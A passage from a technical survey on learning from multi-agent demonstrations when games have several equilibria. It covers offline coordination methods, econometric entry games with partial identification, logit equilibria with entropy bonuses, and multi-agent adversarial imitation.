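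In a simulated task, two arms had to lift a pot and carry it around either side of an obstacle. MIMIC-D completed 15 of 20 runs, and the other methods completed none. With real arms and a basket, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after training on eight demonstrations per side. The arms sometimes set off in opposite directions, then moved in the same direction after replanning. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in highly symmetric settings the agents may still choose incompatible solutions and collide or get stuck.

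### Settling on one convention during training

If the learned policies will replace the whole group, they may not need every convention in the data. A learner could sort the driving records by joint action, select the 80% in which both drivers keep left, and clone only those. Both clones would then always keep left, and the value gap and Nash gap would be zero.

Sorting is harder when actions are continuous and there are many agents. Qiao and colleagues use the chain rule of probability instead:

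$$\pi^{\mathrm{data}}(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^n \pi^{\mathrm{data}}_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

In the driving data, driver 1 chooses Left with probability 0.8, and driver 2 always makes the same choice. Multiplying driver 1's choice probabilities by driver 2's probabilities conditional on that choice gives the joint distribution exactly. But to act this way, driver 2 would have to see driver 1's choice first.

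The method, OMSD, therefore uses the order only in training. For each agent, a diffusion model learns which actions are common given the state and the earlier agents' actions. Training then updates the agents' policies one at a time. Each update moves a policy towards actions that are common in the data given the earlier agents' current actions. It also moves the policy towards actions with higher rewards, as estimated by a *critic*, a model trained on rewards recorded in the data. The finished policies are deterministic and can act at the same time. In the driving game, once driver 1's policy had settled on Left, training would move driver 2's policy towards Left as well.

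In a test with one decision, two agents each chose a number between −1 and 1, and their reward was the product. The data came from two clusters, around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). OMSD earned the maximum of 1 every time. Two methods that kept each agent close to its own recorded actions averaged 0, because their agents sometimes chose numbers with opposite signs.

The larger benchmarks are less informative about imitation. Over nine data sets from a simulated world of simple moving agents, OMSD averaged 126.7 on a scale where 100 is the expert's score. The next best method averaged 87.3 and behavioural cloning 20.6. But in a predator-prey task, OMSD scored 133.9 with data from random policies, which is only possible by using the rewards. On expert data for another task it scored 102.3, below the best method's 126.3. Qiao and colleagues attribute such shortfalls mainly to a weak critic. A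 learner without recorded rewards could still use the sequential decomposition, but it could choose between conventions only by how often each appears in the data.

Agents may fail to coordinate even with a critic that gives the correct value of every joint action, as Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*. If (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are equally good, two agents can agree on all the values and still pick different sides. They call the missing step *strategy agreement*. Agents that train by interacting achieve it by trial and error, because each adapts to what the others have started to do.

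Barde and colleagues recreate this interaction by learning a simulator from the records. The agents practise together in short simulated runs that start from recorded states, and they are penalised where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. This approach also needs recorded rewards, and the agents may not settle on the most common convention in the data.

### What the pool says about payoffs

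Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer firms' profits from the markets the firms enter. In a simple two-firm *entry game*, a firm earns 1 if it is alone in the market, −1 if both firms enter, and 0 if it stays out.

| | Firm 2: In | Firm 2: Out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: In** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **Firm 1: Out** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one firm enters and the other stays out. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games played over time, which typically had two stable mirror-image equilibria and an unstable symmetric one.

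Suppose firm 1 is the only entrant in 70% of the recorded markets and firm 2 is the only entrant in the other 30%. Clones trained separately on each firm would both enter 21% of the time and both stay out another 21% of the time. Each would earn 0.42 less on average than the firm it copies.

Both firms have the same payoffs, so firm 1 is not more profitable even though it enters more often. Exactly one firm enters each time, which implies that a lone firm does not lose money by entering and that a second firm would not gain by joining it. A 50/50 or 99/1 split would imply the same inequalities. The split reveals the *selection rule*, which determines how often each equilibrium occurs.

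*Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) explains an estimation method that Bresnahan and Reiss built on this observation around 1990. In their models, profits differ from market to market, partly for reasons known to the firms but not the researcher. Some markets have room for no firm, some for one and some for two. Although the researcher cannot predict which firm will enter a market with room for one, the model gives a definite probability for each *number* of entrants. Under suitable assumptions, including that each firm's entry lowers the other's profit, those probabilities are enough to estimate the payoffs by maximum likelihood.

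The approach does not work in every game, because the equilibria of a coordination game can differ in how many players take part. De Paula discusses an example of Jovanovic's in which taking part costs each player a random amount between 0 and 1 and brings a benefit $\Delta$ if the other takes part too. Nobody taking part is always an equilibrium. Both taking part is also an equilibrium if both costs are below $\Delta$, which happens with probability $\Delta^2$. If both take part in 36% of the records, $\Delta$ could be 0.6, with both players taking part whenever that is an equilibrium. It could also be 0.9, with both taking part in 44% of the cases where that is an equilibrium. The data are consistent with any value from 0.6 up to 1.

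### Bounds without a selection rule

The number of entrants is also much less useful when firms affect each other differently. *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) analyses an entry game in which firm $i$ earns a random amount $\varepsilon_i$ if alone and $\varepsilon_i - \theta_i$ if the other firm enters. Suppose the two random amounts are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Both firms know both amounts, but the researcher knows neither. If each $\varepsilon_i$ is below $\theta_i$, either firm could be the only entrant.

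Suppose both firms enter in 25% of markets, firm 1 alone enters in 50%, and firm 2 alone enters in 25%. Two very different explanations fit these figures exactly.

| | Equal firms | Unequal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's loss from competition, $\theta_1$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Firm 2's loss from competition, $\theta_2$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Markets where both enter | 25% | 25% |
| Markets where only firm 1 can be the lone entrant | 25% | 50% |
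| Markets where only firm 2 can be the lone entrant | 25% | 8% |
| Markets where either can | 25% | 17% |
| Who enters when either can | always firm 1 | always firm 2 |

One explanation is that the firms are equally vulnerable to competition and firm 1 gets every contested market. The other is that competition hurts firm 2 far more, but firm 2 gets the contested markets. A researcher who assumed that the firms were alike could recover $\theta = 0.5$ from the number of entrants alone, because both firms enter with probability $(1-\theta)^2$. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with a range of answers between these two explanations.

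An ordinary likelihood does not work here because the outcome probabilities can add up to more than 1. In the equal-firms example, "both" is an equilibrium with probability 0.25, and "firm 1 alone" and "firm 2 alone" are each equilibria with probability 0.5. The total is 1.25 because the contested markets are counted twice. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model *incomplete* and shows that it can still identify the payoffs without a rule for choosing between equilibria.

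One way to do this uses a variable that affects only one firm's profit and sometimes takes extreme values. Suppose firm 1's costs are so high in some markets that it never enters. Firm 2 then has no rival to consider, so its entry decisions reveal what it earns alone. Its decisions in markets that firm 1 is certain to enter reveal how much firm 1's presence lowers firm 2's profit. De Paula suggests that long air routes come close to the first case because Southwest tends to avoid them. But few data sets contain enough extreme cases, and relying on them makes the estimates converge slowly.

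Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets*, accept a range of answers instead. Whatever the selection rule, its probabilities lie between 0 and 1. In the two-firm example, firm 1 must therefore be alone at least as often as that is the only equilibrium, and at most as often as it is an equilibrium at all:

$$(1-\theta_1)\,\theta_2 \;\le\; \Pr(\text{firm 1 alone}) \;\le\; \theta_2.$$

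The *identified set* contains every payoff parameter that satisfies such bounds for all outcomes. Unlike the feasible payoff set of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a single known equilibrium, it allows the demonstrations to mix equilibria in unknown proportions.

For larger games, the bounds come from simulation. For each candidate set of parameters, the simulation draws the unobserved parts of profits many times and finds all the pure equilibria for each draw. If there is only one equilibrium, it adds one to both the lower and the upper count for its outcome. If there are several, each adds one to the upper count only. The candidate is kept if the observed frequencies lie between the resulting bounds, with an allowance for sampling error.

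They applied this to 2,742 US airline markets from 2001, with six possible entrants and therefore 64 possible outcomes. The number of entrants no longer adequately described the outcome, because a market might support either one large airline or two small ones. Although the method allows the selection rule to differ between markets, the bounds were tight enough to show that large airlines affect their competitors' profits differently from Southwest and other low-cost carriers, and that an airline with a larger presence at an airport reduces its rivals' profits more.

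The bounds do not use all the information in games with many players, because they do not require the selection probabilities to add up to one. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) uses the smallest set of parameter values that the data allow, again without choosing a selection rule.

A researcher can also estimate the selection rule along with the payoffs, as Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010) did for contractors bidding on highway projects in California. The estimated rule makes it possible to simulate complete outcomes, which payoffs alone do not allow. But if the rule is given the wrong form, the payoff estimates are distorted too, and de Paula warns that the rule may change with the policy under study. A new law or a public announcement can draw everyone's attention to a different equilibrium. The share $p(z)$ in a latent-variable policy has the same weakness, because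 it describes how often groups followed each convention under the old circumstances.

### Finding out whether the data are mixed

Many estimators for games with private information avoid the selection problem by assuming that players in markets with the same observed features play the same equilibrium. The researcher first estimates how often each player takes each action, then looks for payoffs that make those frequencies best responses to each other. This method doesn't require computing any equilibria, but it is valid only if the assumption holds.

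De Paula gives an example that shows what is at stake. Two players each decide whether to act. Acting is worth $\alpha = -3.5$ if the other does not act and $\Delta = 10.5$ more if the other does, plus a private random amount with a logistic distribution. In a symmetric equilibrium, the probability $p$ that a player acts satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \Delta\,p.$$

The equation has three solutions, with $p$ equal to about 0.047, 0.204 and 0.999. Suppose half the markets play the lowest and half the highest. The pooled frequency is then 0.523, which is not an equilibrium. A researcher who knows $\alpha$ and puts this frequency into the equation will estimate $\Delta$ as 6.9 instead of 10.5, and more data will not correct the error.

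If the researcher can separate the two kinds of market, the mixture helps, because the two equilibria together determine both $\alpha$ and $\Delta$. Similarly, rivals with different policies help determine payoffs in the games that Liu and Lin study.

Correlation between the players' actions can reveal an unlabelled mixture. When their private information is independent, their actions are uncorrelated at any one equilibrium, so a correlation across otherwise identical markets points to several equilibria. In the example, both players act in 50% of the pooled markets, but would do so in only 27% if their actions were independent. De Paula and Tang turned this into a formal test and showed that the sign of the correlation reveals whether the players benefit from acting together, as they do here, or from acting differently.

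A learner could make the same check before cloning. In the 80/20 driving data, both drivers keep left in 80% of the records. If they chose sides independently, both would keep left in only 64%. The correlation might also come from something the players could see but that was not recorded, such as a road sign. This matters for inferring payoffs, but independent clones lose the correlation whatever its cause.

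Detecting a mixture of equilibria is easier than separating it. Records of two players with two actions each give three independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the five unknowns in a mixture of two equilibria: each player's action probability in each equilibrium and the share of records from one of them. With three players, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns. Several records of the same group also provide more frequencies without adding unknowns, if the group keeps to its equilibrium.

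Extra assumptions can make up for missing data. De Paula describes how Sweeting studied the timing of commercial breaks on radio stations by assuming that the data came from a mixture of two symmetric equilibria. With a mixture, the number of stations that choose a given time varies more from market to market than it would under one equilibrium, and the extra variation carries information about the stations' payoffs. This approach needs a short list of equilibria, but some models of price competition have hundreds of millions, according to work cited in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*.

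*Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) still assumes that markets in the same state play the same equilibrium. Researchers who observe each market for long enough can relax this assumption by estimating the markets separately, or test whether it is safe to combine them. In *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) propose tests that compare the markets' action probabilities, their transitions between states, and how often they visit each state in the long run. In their simulations, the long-run test detected differences well even with few markets and short records. Researchers cannot tell from a rejection whether the markets differ in their equilibria or in their payoffs. If only the equilibria differ, researchers who can tell the markets apart can still combine their data to estimate payoffs,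 but if the payoffs differ too, they need a separate estimate for each market.

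## Making the equilibrium unique with entropy

A single agent with many optimal policies can settle on one by choosing the most random. Several researchers have extended this idea to games by giving every player a bonus for randomness, or entropy. A large enough bonus leaves the game with only one equilibrium. Any bonus makes the players take every action some of the time, so their recorded play covers more of the game.

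### From a bonus to the logit equilibrium

The entropy of a policy, $\mathcal H(\pi_i) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log \pi_i(a)$, is 0 if the player always takes the same action and $\log m$ if all $m$ actions are equally likely. In a one-shot game, let $u_i(a)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff from action $a$, given how the others play. Suppose the player maximises

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,u_i(a) + \tau\,\mathcal H(\pi_i),$$

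where $\tau > 0$ is the *temperature*. A little more probability on action $a$ changes this total at the rate $u_i(a) - \tau\log\pi_i(a) - \tau$. At the maximum the rate is the same for every action, since otherwise the player would gain by moving probability from one action to another. It follows that

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\exp\left(u_i(a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(u_i(a')/\tau\right)}.$$

A joint policy that satisfies this formula for every player is a *logit equilibrium*. It is a fixed point, because each $u_i$ depends on the other players' probabilities. The formula approaches an exact best response as the temperature falls towards zero, and a uniform choice as the temperature rises. In a Markov game, the players receive the bonus at every step, and $u_i(a)$ becomes the long-run value of the action, including future bonuses.

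*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the concept and proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Its players make mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often they make it. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces this kind of noisy choice to earlier work by mathematical psychologists and statisticians. A player who always picks the action that looks best, but misjudges each payoff by independent, Gumbel-distributed noise, chooses with the same logit probabilities.

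### How much entropy the Stag Hunt needs

If each hunter chooses Stag with probability $p$, Stag is worth $3p$ and Hare $1-p$. The logit formula then becomes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4p-1}{\tau}.$$

Both hunters must use the same $p$. If one chose Stag less often than the other, that hunter would have the partner more likely to choose Stag, and so would have to choose Stag more often, which is a contradiction.

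| Temperature | Probability of Stag at each logit equilibrium | Nash gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.99995 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 0.03, 0.13 and 0.999994 | 0.02, 0.06 and 0.00002 |

There is one solution at temperature 1 and three at 0.25, each near one of the three Nash equilibria. The number of solutions changes at a temperature of about 0.279. The formula depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so doubling every payoff would double that threshold.

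Above the threshold, the only remaining equilibrium favours Stag, whatever the experts did. Experts who nearly always hunt hare can be at a logit equilibrium only below 0.279, where the game has two other equilibria. Uniqueness makes the solver's output predictable, but the demonstrations affect that output only through the payoffs the learner infers from them.

Entropy works less well in the driving game. The equilibrium condition is $\log(p/(1-p)) = (2p-1)/\tau$, and when $\tau$ is at least 0.5 its only solution is for each driver to choose a side by coin toss. Exchanging Left and Right leaves the game unchanged, so a unique equilibrium has to treat the two sides alike and cannot be a convention. At temperature 0.25 both conventions are equilibria again, with drivers keeping to their side about 98% of the time. The entropy bonus cannot break the tie between them, but a penalty for departing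 from recorded play could.

### Which theorems guarantee uniqueness

McKelvey and Palfrey's uniqueness result applies in the limit as errors vanish. Logit equilibria then approach Nash equilibria, and in generic games (those without special coincidences among the payoffs) the limit selects exactly one. The path to it starts at a very high temperature, where the only logit equilibrium is near uniform play, and follows that equilibrium as the temperature falls. In the Stag Hunt, the probability of Stag along this path rises from 0.5 through 0.62 and 0.94 towards 1. The other two equilibria appear at 0.279, away from this path. The result therefore gives a rule for selecting an equilibrium, but there can still be several logit equilibria at a given temperature.

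A sufficient condition for uniqueness in any one-shot game appears in work by Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*. Let $\delta$ be the most that one player's switch can change what another player earns from a fixed action. With $n$ players, the logit equilibrium is unique if every player's temperature satisfies

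$$\tau > \delta\,(n-1),$$

and a common model of reinforcement learning then converges to it. In the Stag Hunt a partner's switch can change the payoff for Stag by 3, so the condition asks for a temperature above 3. That is about eleven times the true threshold, and hunters at that temperature choose Stag only 62% of the time.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains such conditions through contraction. At a high enough temperature, applying the logit response to any two joint policies brings them closer together, so there can be only one fixed point. *DICE* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language models. Its threshold also grows with the number of agents, but it includes a milder condition for agents that affect one another only weakly.

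In two-player zero-sum games, the logit equilibrium is unique at every temperature $\tau > 0$. Adding player 1's entropy bonus to player 1's payoff and subtracting player 2's gives $f(x,y) = u(x,y) + \tau\mathcal H(x) - \tau\mathcal H(y)$, which player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises. If there were two logit equilibria, the chain of inequalities used earlier for Nash equilibria would hold with $f$ in place of $u$. But each player now has only one best reply, so at least one inequality would be strict, which is impossible because the chain begins and ends with the same number. Matching pennies with the option to pass has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but in its only logit equilibrium, at every temperature, both players choose heads, tails and pass with probability 1/3 each.

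The guarantee also holds for networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves this for every positive temperature and extends it to games with many steps by working backwards from the last step. But all the players have to randomise. In a seven-player example in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), several outcomes remained possible when only some players explored.

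Hussain and colleagues extend the any-temperature result to a wider class, the *monotone* games. This class includes games in which one concave function captures all the players' incentives, but the Stag Hunt is not one of them. The hunters' shared payoff captures their incentives, but it is not concave. It is 1 at (Hare, Hare) and 3 at (Stag, Stag), so a concave function would be at least 2 halfway between them, but the payoff there is only 1.

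Papers on inferring payoffs often omit the condition. Freihaut and Ramponi state that entropy gives general Markov games a unique equilibrium, and cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, whose theorem covers competitive network games. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, make the same claim without the condition. Coordination problems can still arise in their games, even though a player's own payoff depends only on the state and that player's action. For example, two drivers' choices can lead to a "safe" state that pays 1 or a "crash" state that pays 0. At a low temperature, the drivers again have several logit equilibria.

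*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) instead builds the condition into the inference, searching only among payoffs that guarantee a unique logit equilibrium at every positive temperature. This restriction is severe for ordinary payoff tables, because each pair of players must be in a zero-sum game, apart from bonuses and penalties attached to a player's own actions. The method suits a designer who can set tolls and subsidies, which is the use the paper demonstrates. A learner studying existing experts can't choose their payoffs, which may lie outside this class.

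### What random experts reveal about unvisited states

Experts at a logit equilibrium play every action with positive probability, so they eventually visit every state that any joint policy can reach. This keeps the concentrability coefficient finite and can reveal the threats that exact Nash players never carry out.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$ and temperature 1, one logit equilibrium has each player defect about 0.8% of the time while the state is intact. The first defection comes after 65 rounds on average, and about 12% of discounted play takes place in the broken state, where each player defects 77% of the time. Entropy therefore puts the broken state in the recorded play, so a cloning algorithm can learn how the players respond to a defection. But entropy does not make the equilibrium unique here, because at the same temperature the game has another logit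 equilibrium, in which each player defects 77% of the time in either state.

Coverage also drops quickly as the temperature falls. In the cooperative equilibrium at temperature 0.25, a player in the intact state defects less than once in $10^{26}$ rounds. Every state still has positive probability, but no data set would contain the broken state.

### Payoffs averaged over the opponent

Taking logarithms in the logit formula turns probabilities into payoffs. For player 1 in a two-player Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi obtain

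$$\sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, r_1(s,a,b) = \tau\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s'),$$

where $V$ is a function of the state that the learner does not know. The left side is the payoff for action $a$, averaged over what the opponent does. With ten actions each, the equation constrains 10 averages per state, but the payoff function has 100 entries.

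In the Stag Hunt, the unknowns are again $d_S$, the advantage of Stag when the partner chooses Stag, and $d_H$, the advantage of Hare when the partner chooses Hare. At temperature 1, the record gives one equation:

$$0.94\,d_S - 0.06\,d_H \approx 2.76.$$

The true values, 3 and 1, satisfy it, but so do 2.76 and −2.76, which make Stag better by 2.76 whatever the partner does. Random experts therefore do not rule out the possibility that Stag is dominant and (Hare, Hare) is not an equilibrium.

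They do make the opposite error much harder. A mismatch can be an equilibrium only if $d_S$ is zero or negative, and by the equation, $d_H$ must then be about −46 or lower, far outside the scale of the game. This fits Freihaut and Ramponi's results when they repeated their experiment with logit experts. In simple games, the inferred payoffs created no new pure equilibria and correlated more strongly with the true payoffs than those inferred from Nash experts.

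Wider exploration is enough to explain the result, though Freihaut and Ramponi also credit the uniqueness of the equilibrium. Their equation holds at any logit equilibrium, even if the game has others. Uniqueness matters only later, when the learner solves the inferred game.

How many samples does this take? Suppose each expert takes every action with probability at least $\pi_{\min}$, and the learner can sample the outcome of any joint action in any state. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound is on the order of

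$$\frac{\gamma^2\, r_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A_1|\,|\mathcal A_2|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\pi_{\min}^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest payoff and $\epsilon$ the permitted gain from deviating, with entropy bonuses included. Halving $\pi_{\min}$ multiplies the requirement by 16. For Stag Hunt experts at temperature 1, $1/\pi_{\min}^4$ is about 80,000, and near (Stag, Stag) at temperature 0.25 it is about $7 \times 10^{20}$. The factor $\gamma^2$ cannot hold for one-shot games, where it would make the requirement zero although the learner still has to estimate the experts' policies. The dependence on $\pi_{\min}$ is easier to believe, because recovering one payoff from an average means dividing by the probability of the opponent's action.

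### Structure that pins the payoffs down

Freihaut and Ramponi can identify the payoffs themselves, up to a constant, if they are *additively separable*:

$$r_1(s,a,b) = r_1^A(s,a) + r_1^B(s,b).$$

The learner also needs data from two environments whose transition rules differ enough to satisfy a rank condition, which ensures that there are enough independent equations. But assuming separable payoffs excludes much of the problem. Players with separable payoffs can affect one another's incentives only by changing the state. In a one-shot game, the advantage of one action over another therefore never depends on the opponent, so each player has a dominant action. Neither the Stag Hunt nor the driving game has separable payoffs.

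Without separability, a second opponent can help identify the averaged payoff, again up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi's theorem requires the two opponents to induce different transitions but the same averaged payoff. In most games, changing the opponent also changes the averaged payoff, as it does for the hunters.

Zero-sum games give more equations because both players' behaviour depends on the same payoff table. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For one-shot games with $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions, the logit formulas become $m_1 + m_2 - 2$ linear equations in the $d$ weights. The weights are identifiable if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank $d$. Two players with ten actions each give 18 equations, enough for up to 18 weights but not for an unrestricted table of 100 payoffs.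 Liao and colleagues estimate the players' policies, then solve the equations for the weights by least squares. When the rank is below $d$, they estimate the set of all weights that fit.

Villin and Dimitrakakis get additional equations by observing the same agents in different groups. Each agent in their model cares about its own payoff plus a multiple of the others' average payoff, where the multiple measures altruism and can be negative. One group's behaviour leaves the payoffs ambiguous even if the learner knows the altruism levels. If every agent appears in two groups that create sufficiently different transitions, the learner can recover the agents' own payoffs up to a constant. Three agents who play a two-player game in pairs can be enough, since each agent meets two partners.

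In the experiments, including a cooking game with antisocial chefs, this separated an agent's preferences about its own outcomes from its preferences about others' outcomes. Learners that did not separate the two could produce adversarial policies when asked for altruistic ones.

A learner who can take part in the game may do better still. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault and colleagues consider a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who replies by the logit formula. A single follower has only one logit reply to each policy at any positive temperature, so the problem of multiple equilibria does not arise. The paper proves that in some games a leader who keeps to one policy cannot guarantee a small loss, however many replies it observes. In the Stag Hunt, a leader who always chose Stag would learn $d_S$ but nothing about $d_H$. It could learn $d_H$ by always choosing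 Hare for some rounds.

Their algorithm chooses the leader's policies to make the follower's replies informative. After $K$ rounds with $d$ unknown weights, the leader's loss from acting on the inferred payoffs is at most on the order of $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$, so halving the loss takes about four times as many rounds. This result requires experimenting on the follower, which a fixed collection of demonstrations does not allow.

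### Estimating the temperature

All these equations contain the temperature $\tau$, which we cannot infer from demonstrations alone. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged, so a careful player in a low-stakes game can look the same as a careless player in a high-stakes game.

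For zero-sum games, they solve this by assuming a fixed overall size for the payoff weights. They estimate the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares, then choose the temperature that gives the weights that size. The table shows the results for random games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 samples.

| Method | Temperature used | Error in the payoff weights |
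|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | estimated | 0.12 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.50 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.04 |

The true weights had length 1, so the two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the temperature halves the weights, which gives an error of 0.5, and assuming double the temperature doubles them, which gives an error of 1. The estimated relative importance of the features is right in both cases. Virk and colleagues' method had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the correct length. When they gave it a wrong length, it still recovered the relative weights, but the estimated temperature was off in proportion.

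The ratio is enough to predict the same players in a new game if their temperature stays the same. The scale of the payoffs matters if the players become more careful, or if the learner has to compare the payoffs with something measured separately, such as money.

If the payoffs are known, the temperature can be estimated directly. Bland and Turocy (2023) compare two ways of doing this by maximum likelihood. One computes the logit equilibria for each candidate temperature and compares them with the data. The other takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs about each other, calculates the expected payoffs, and fits the logit formula to those, which doesn't require choosing which equilibrium the players are at. For example, if hunters choose Stag 94% of the time, their expected payoffs are 2.82 from Stag and 0.06 from Hare, which implies a temperature of about 1.

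### The price of the bonus

A logit equilibrium is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. No player can raise the sum of payoff and bonus by deviating, so a deviation can gain at most what it gives up in bonus. With at most $m$ actions per player, this means

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{\tau\log m}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and four actions, guaranteeing a Nash gap of 0.1 requires a temperature of about 0.0007, but guaranteeing uniqueness requires a higher one. At the temperature that Hussain and colleagues require for uniqueness, the bound on the Nash gap is at least $\delta(n-1)\log m$ even in a one-shot game. This is 2.1 in the Stag Hunt, where no Nash gap can exceed 3. The Stag Hunt does have a range of temperatures just above 0.279 where the equilibrium is both unique and nearly an exact Nash equilibrium, but finding that range required solving the game.

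Some papers report only how much a player could gain by changing strategy when the entropy bonus is counted. By that measure every logit equilibrium scores zero, including the hunters' equilibrium at temperature 3, where each hunter could gain 0.56 in actual payoff. For this reason, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends measuring exploitability in the original game.

Players can also earn less overall. In 35 randomly generated games with five or seven players, Hussain and colleagues found that average total payoff tended to fall as the temperature rose, though not in every game. In two of their other examples, learners who kept cycling without reaching an equilibrium earned more than learners who converged.

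Real experts may not make mistakes in this way. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to various laboratory experiments, but a good fit can be weak evidence for the model. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the general version, which doesn't specify the distribution of the errors, can fit any behaviour in any one-shot game. The logit version is more restrictive when the payoffs are known. In the Stag Hunt, it rules out both hunters choosing Stag 40% of the time, because Stag would then be the better action and the hunters would have to choose it more than half the time.

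That test disappears when the payoffs are unknown too. Any record of a one-shot game in which every action appears fits the logit formula exactly if the learner sets

$$r_i(a) = \tau\log\pi_i(a_i).$$

These payoffs ignore the other players, so the inferred game's logit equilibrium is unique, and it reproduces the record. The inferred game contains no more information than a clone. Finding evidence against the logit assumption requires restricting the payoffs or observing the same players in several situations.

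Experts who never make certain mistakes also cause a problem. If an action never appears in the data, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, and the learner has to substitute a finite number that the data do not determine. The second of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two methods does not assume the logit formula. It first infers which policies the agents might be following, then infers payoffs that would make those policies reasonably close to optimal. In their tests, it did better than methods that assumed a particular kind of error.

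## Adversarial imitation and its uniqueness assumption

The entropy tie-break also appears in multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Song and colleagues proposed in 2018 and later studies often use as a baseline. It extends GAIL, the single-agent method Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Song and colleagues derive their method from payoffs and equilibria, assuming that the game has only one solution. Their algorithm skips the step that would require choosing between equilibria.

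### Inferring payoffs and solving the game

The derivation combines two operations. The forward operator takes payoff functions and returns the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy:

$$\mathrm{MARL}(r) = \arg\min_{\pi,\,v}\; \sum_{i}\sum_{s}\Big(v_i(s) - \mathbb E_{a_i\sim\pi_i}\,q_i(s,a_i)\Big) - \mathcal H(\pi), \qquad v_i(s) \ge q_i(s,a_i).$$

Here $q_i(s,a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from action $a_i$ if the others follow $\pi$, and $v_i(s)$ must be at least as large as the highest of these payoffs. The double sum is therefore how much the players lose by not choosing best replies. It is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium, and the entropy term favours the most random equilibrium.

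As printed, the formula can also be minimized by strategies that do not fully satisfy the equilibrium condition but have more entropy. If the Stag Hunt's payoffs were a tenth as large, two hunters who toss coins would score −1.29, below the mixed equilibrium's −1.12, so the minimum would not be an equilibrium. Song and colleagues, however, describe the result as an exact equilibrium.

The inverse operator takes the experts' joint policy and returns payoffs:

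$$\mathrm{MAIRL}(\pi^E) = \arg\max_{r}\; \sum_i\Big(V_i^{\pi^E} - \max_{\pi_i'}\big(V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}^E} + \beta\,\mathcal H_i(\pi_i')\big)\Big) - \psi(r).$$

It looks for payoffs under which the experts' policies outperform deviations by a single player by as much as possible. The penalty $\psi$ discourages some payoff functions, and $\beta$ is the weight on entropy. Because each player faces opponents who keep to their recorded policies, the problem splits into a single-agent problem for each player, as in Fu and colleagues' method.

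Song and colleagues' theorem describes what happens when the forward operator solves the game that the inverse operator has inferred:

$$\mathrm{MARL}\big(\mathrm{MAIRL}(\pi^E)\big) = \arg\min_\pi \sum_i \Big(\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}^E} - \rho_{\pi^E}\big) - \beta\,\mathcal H_i(\pi_i)\Big).$$

The function $\psi_i^*$ measures the difference between two occupancy measures. Apart from the entropy term, each player gets a policy that could replace that player's expert policy, while the other experts keep theirs, without changing the pattern of play. The theorem requires a separate convex penalty for each player and a unique solution to the forward problem for every payoff function the inverse operator might return. Song and colleagues explain in a footnote that they have to assume uniqueness because the set of Nash equilibria is not always convex.

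### The most random equilibrium is not the demonstrated one

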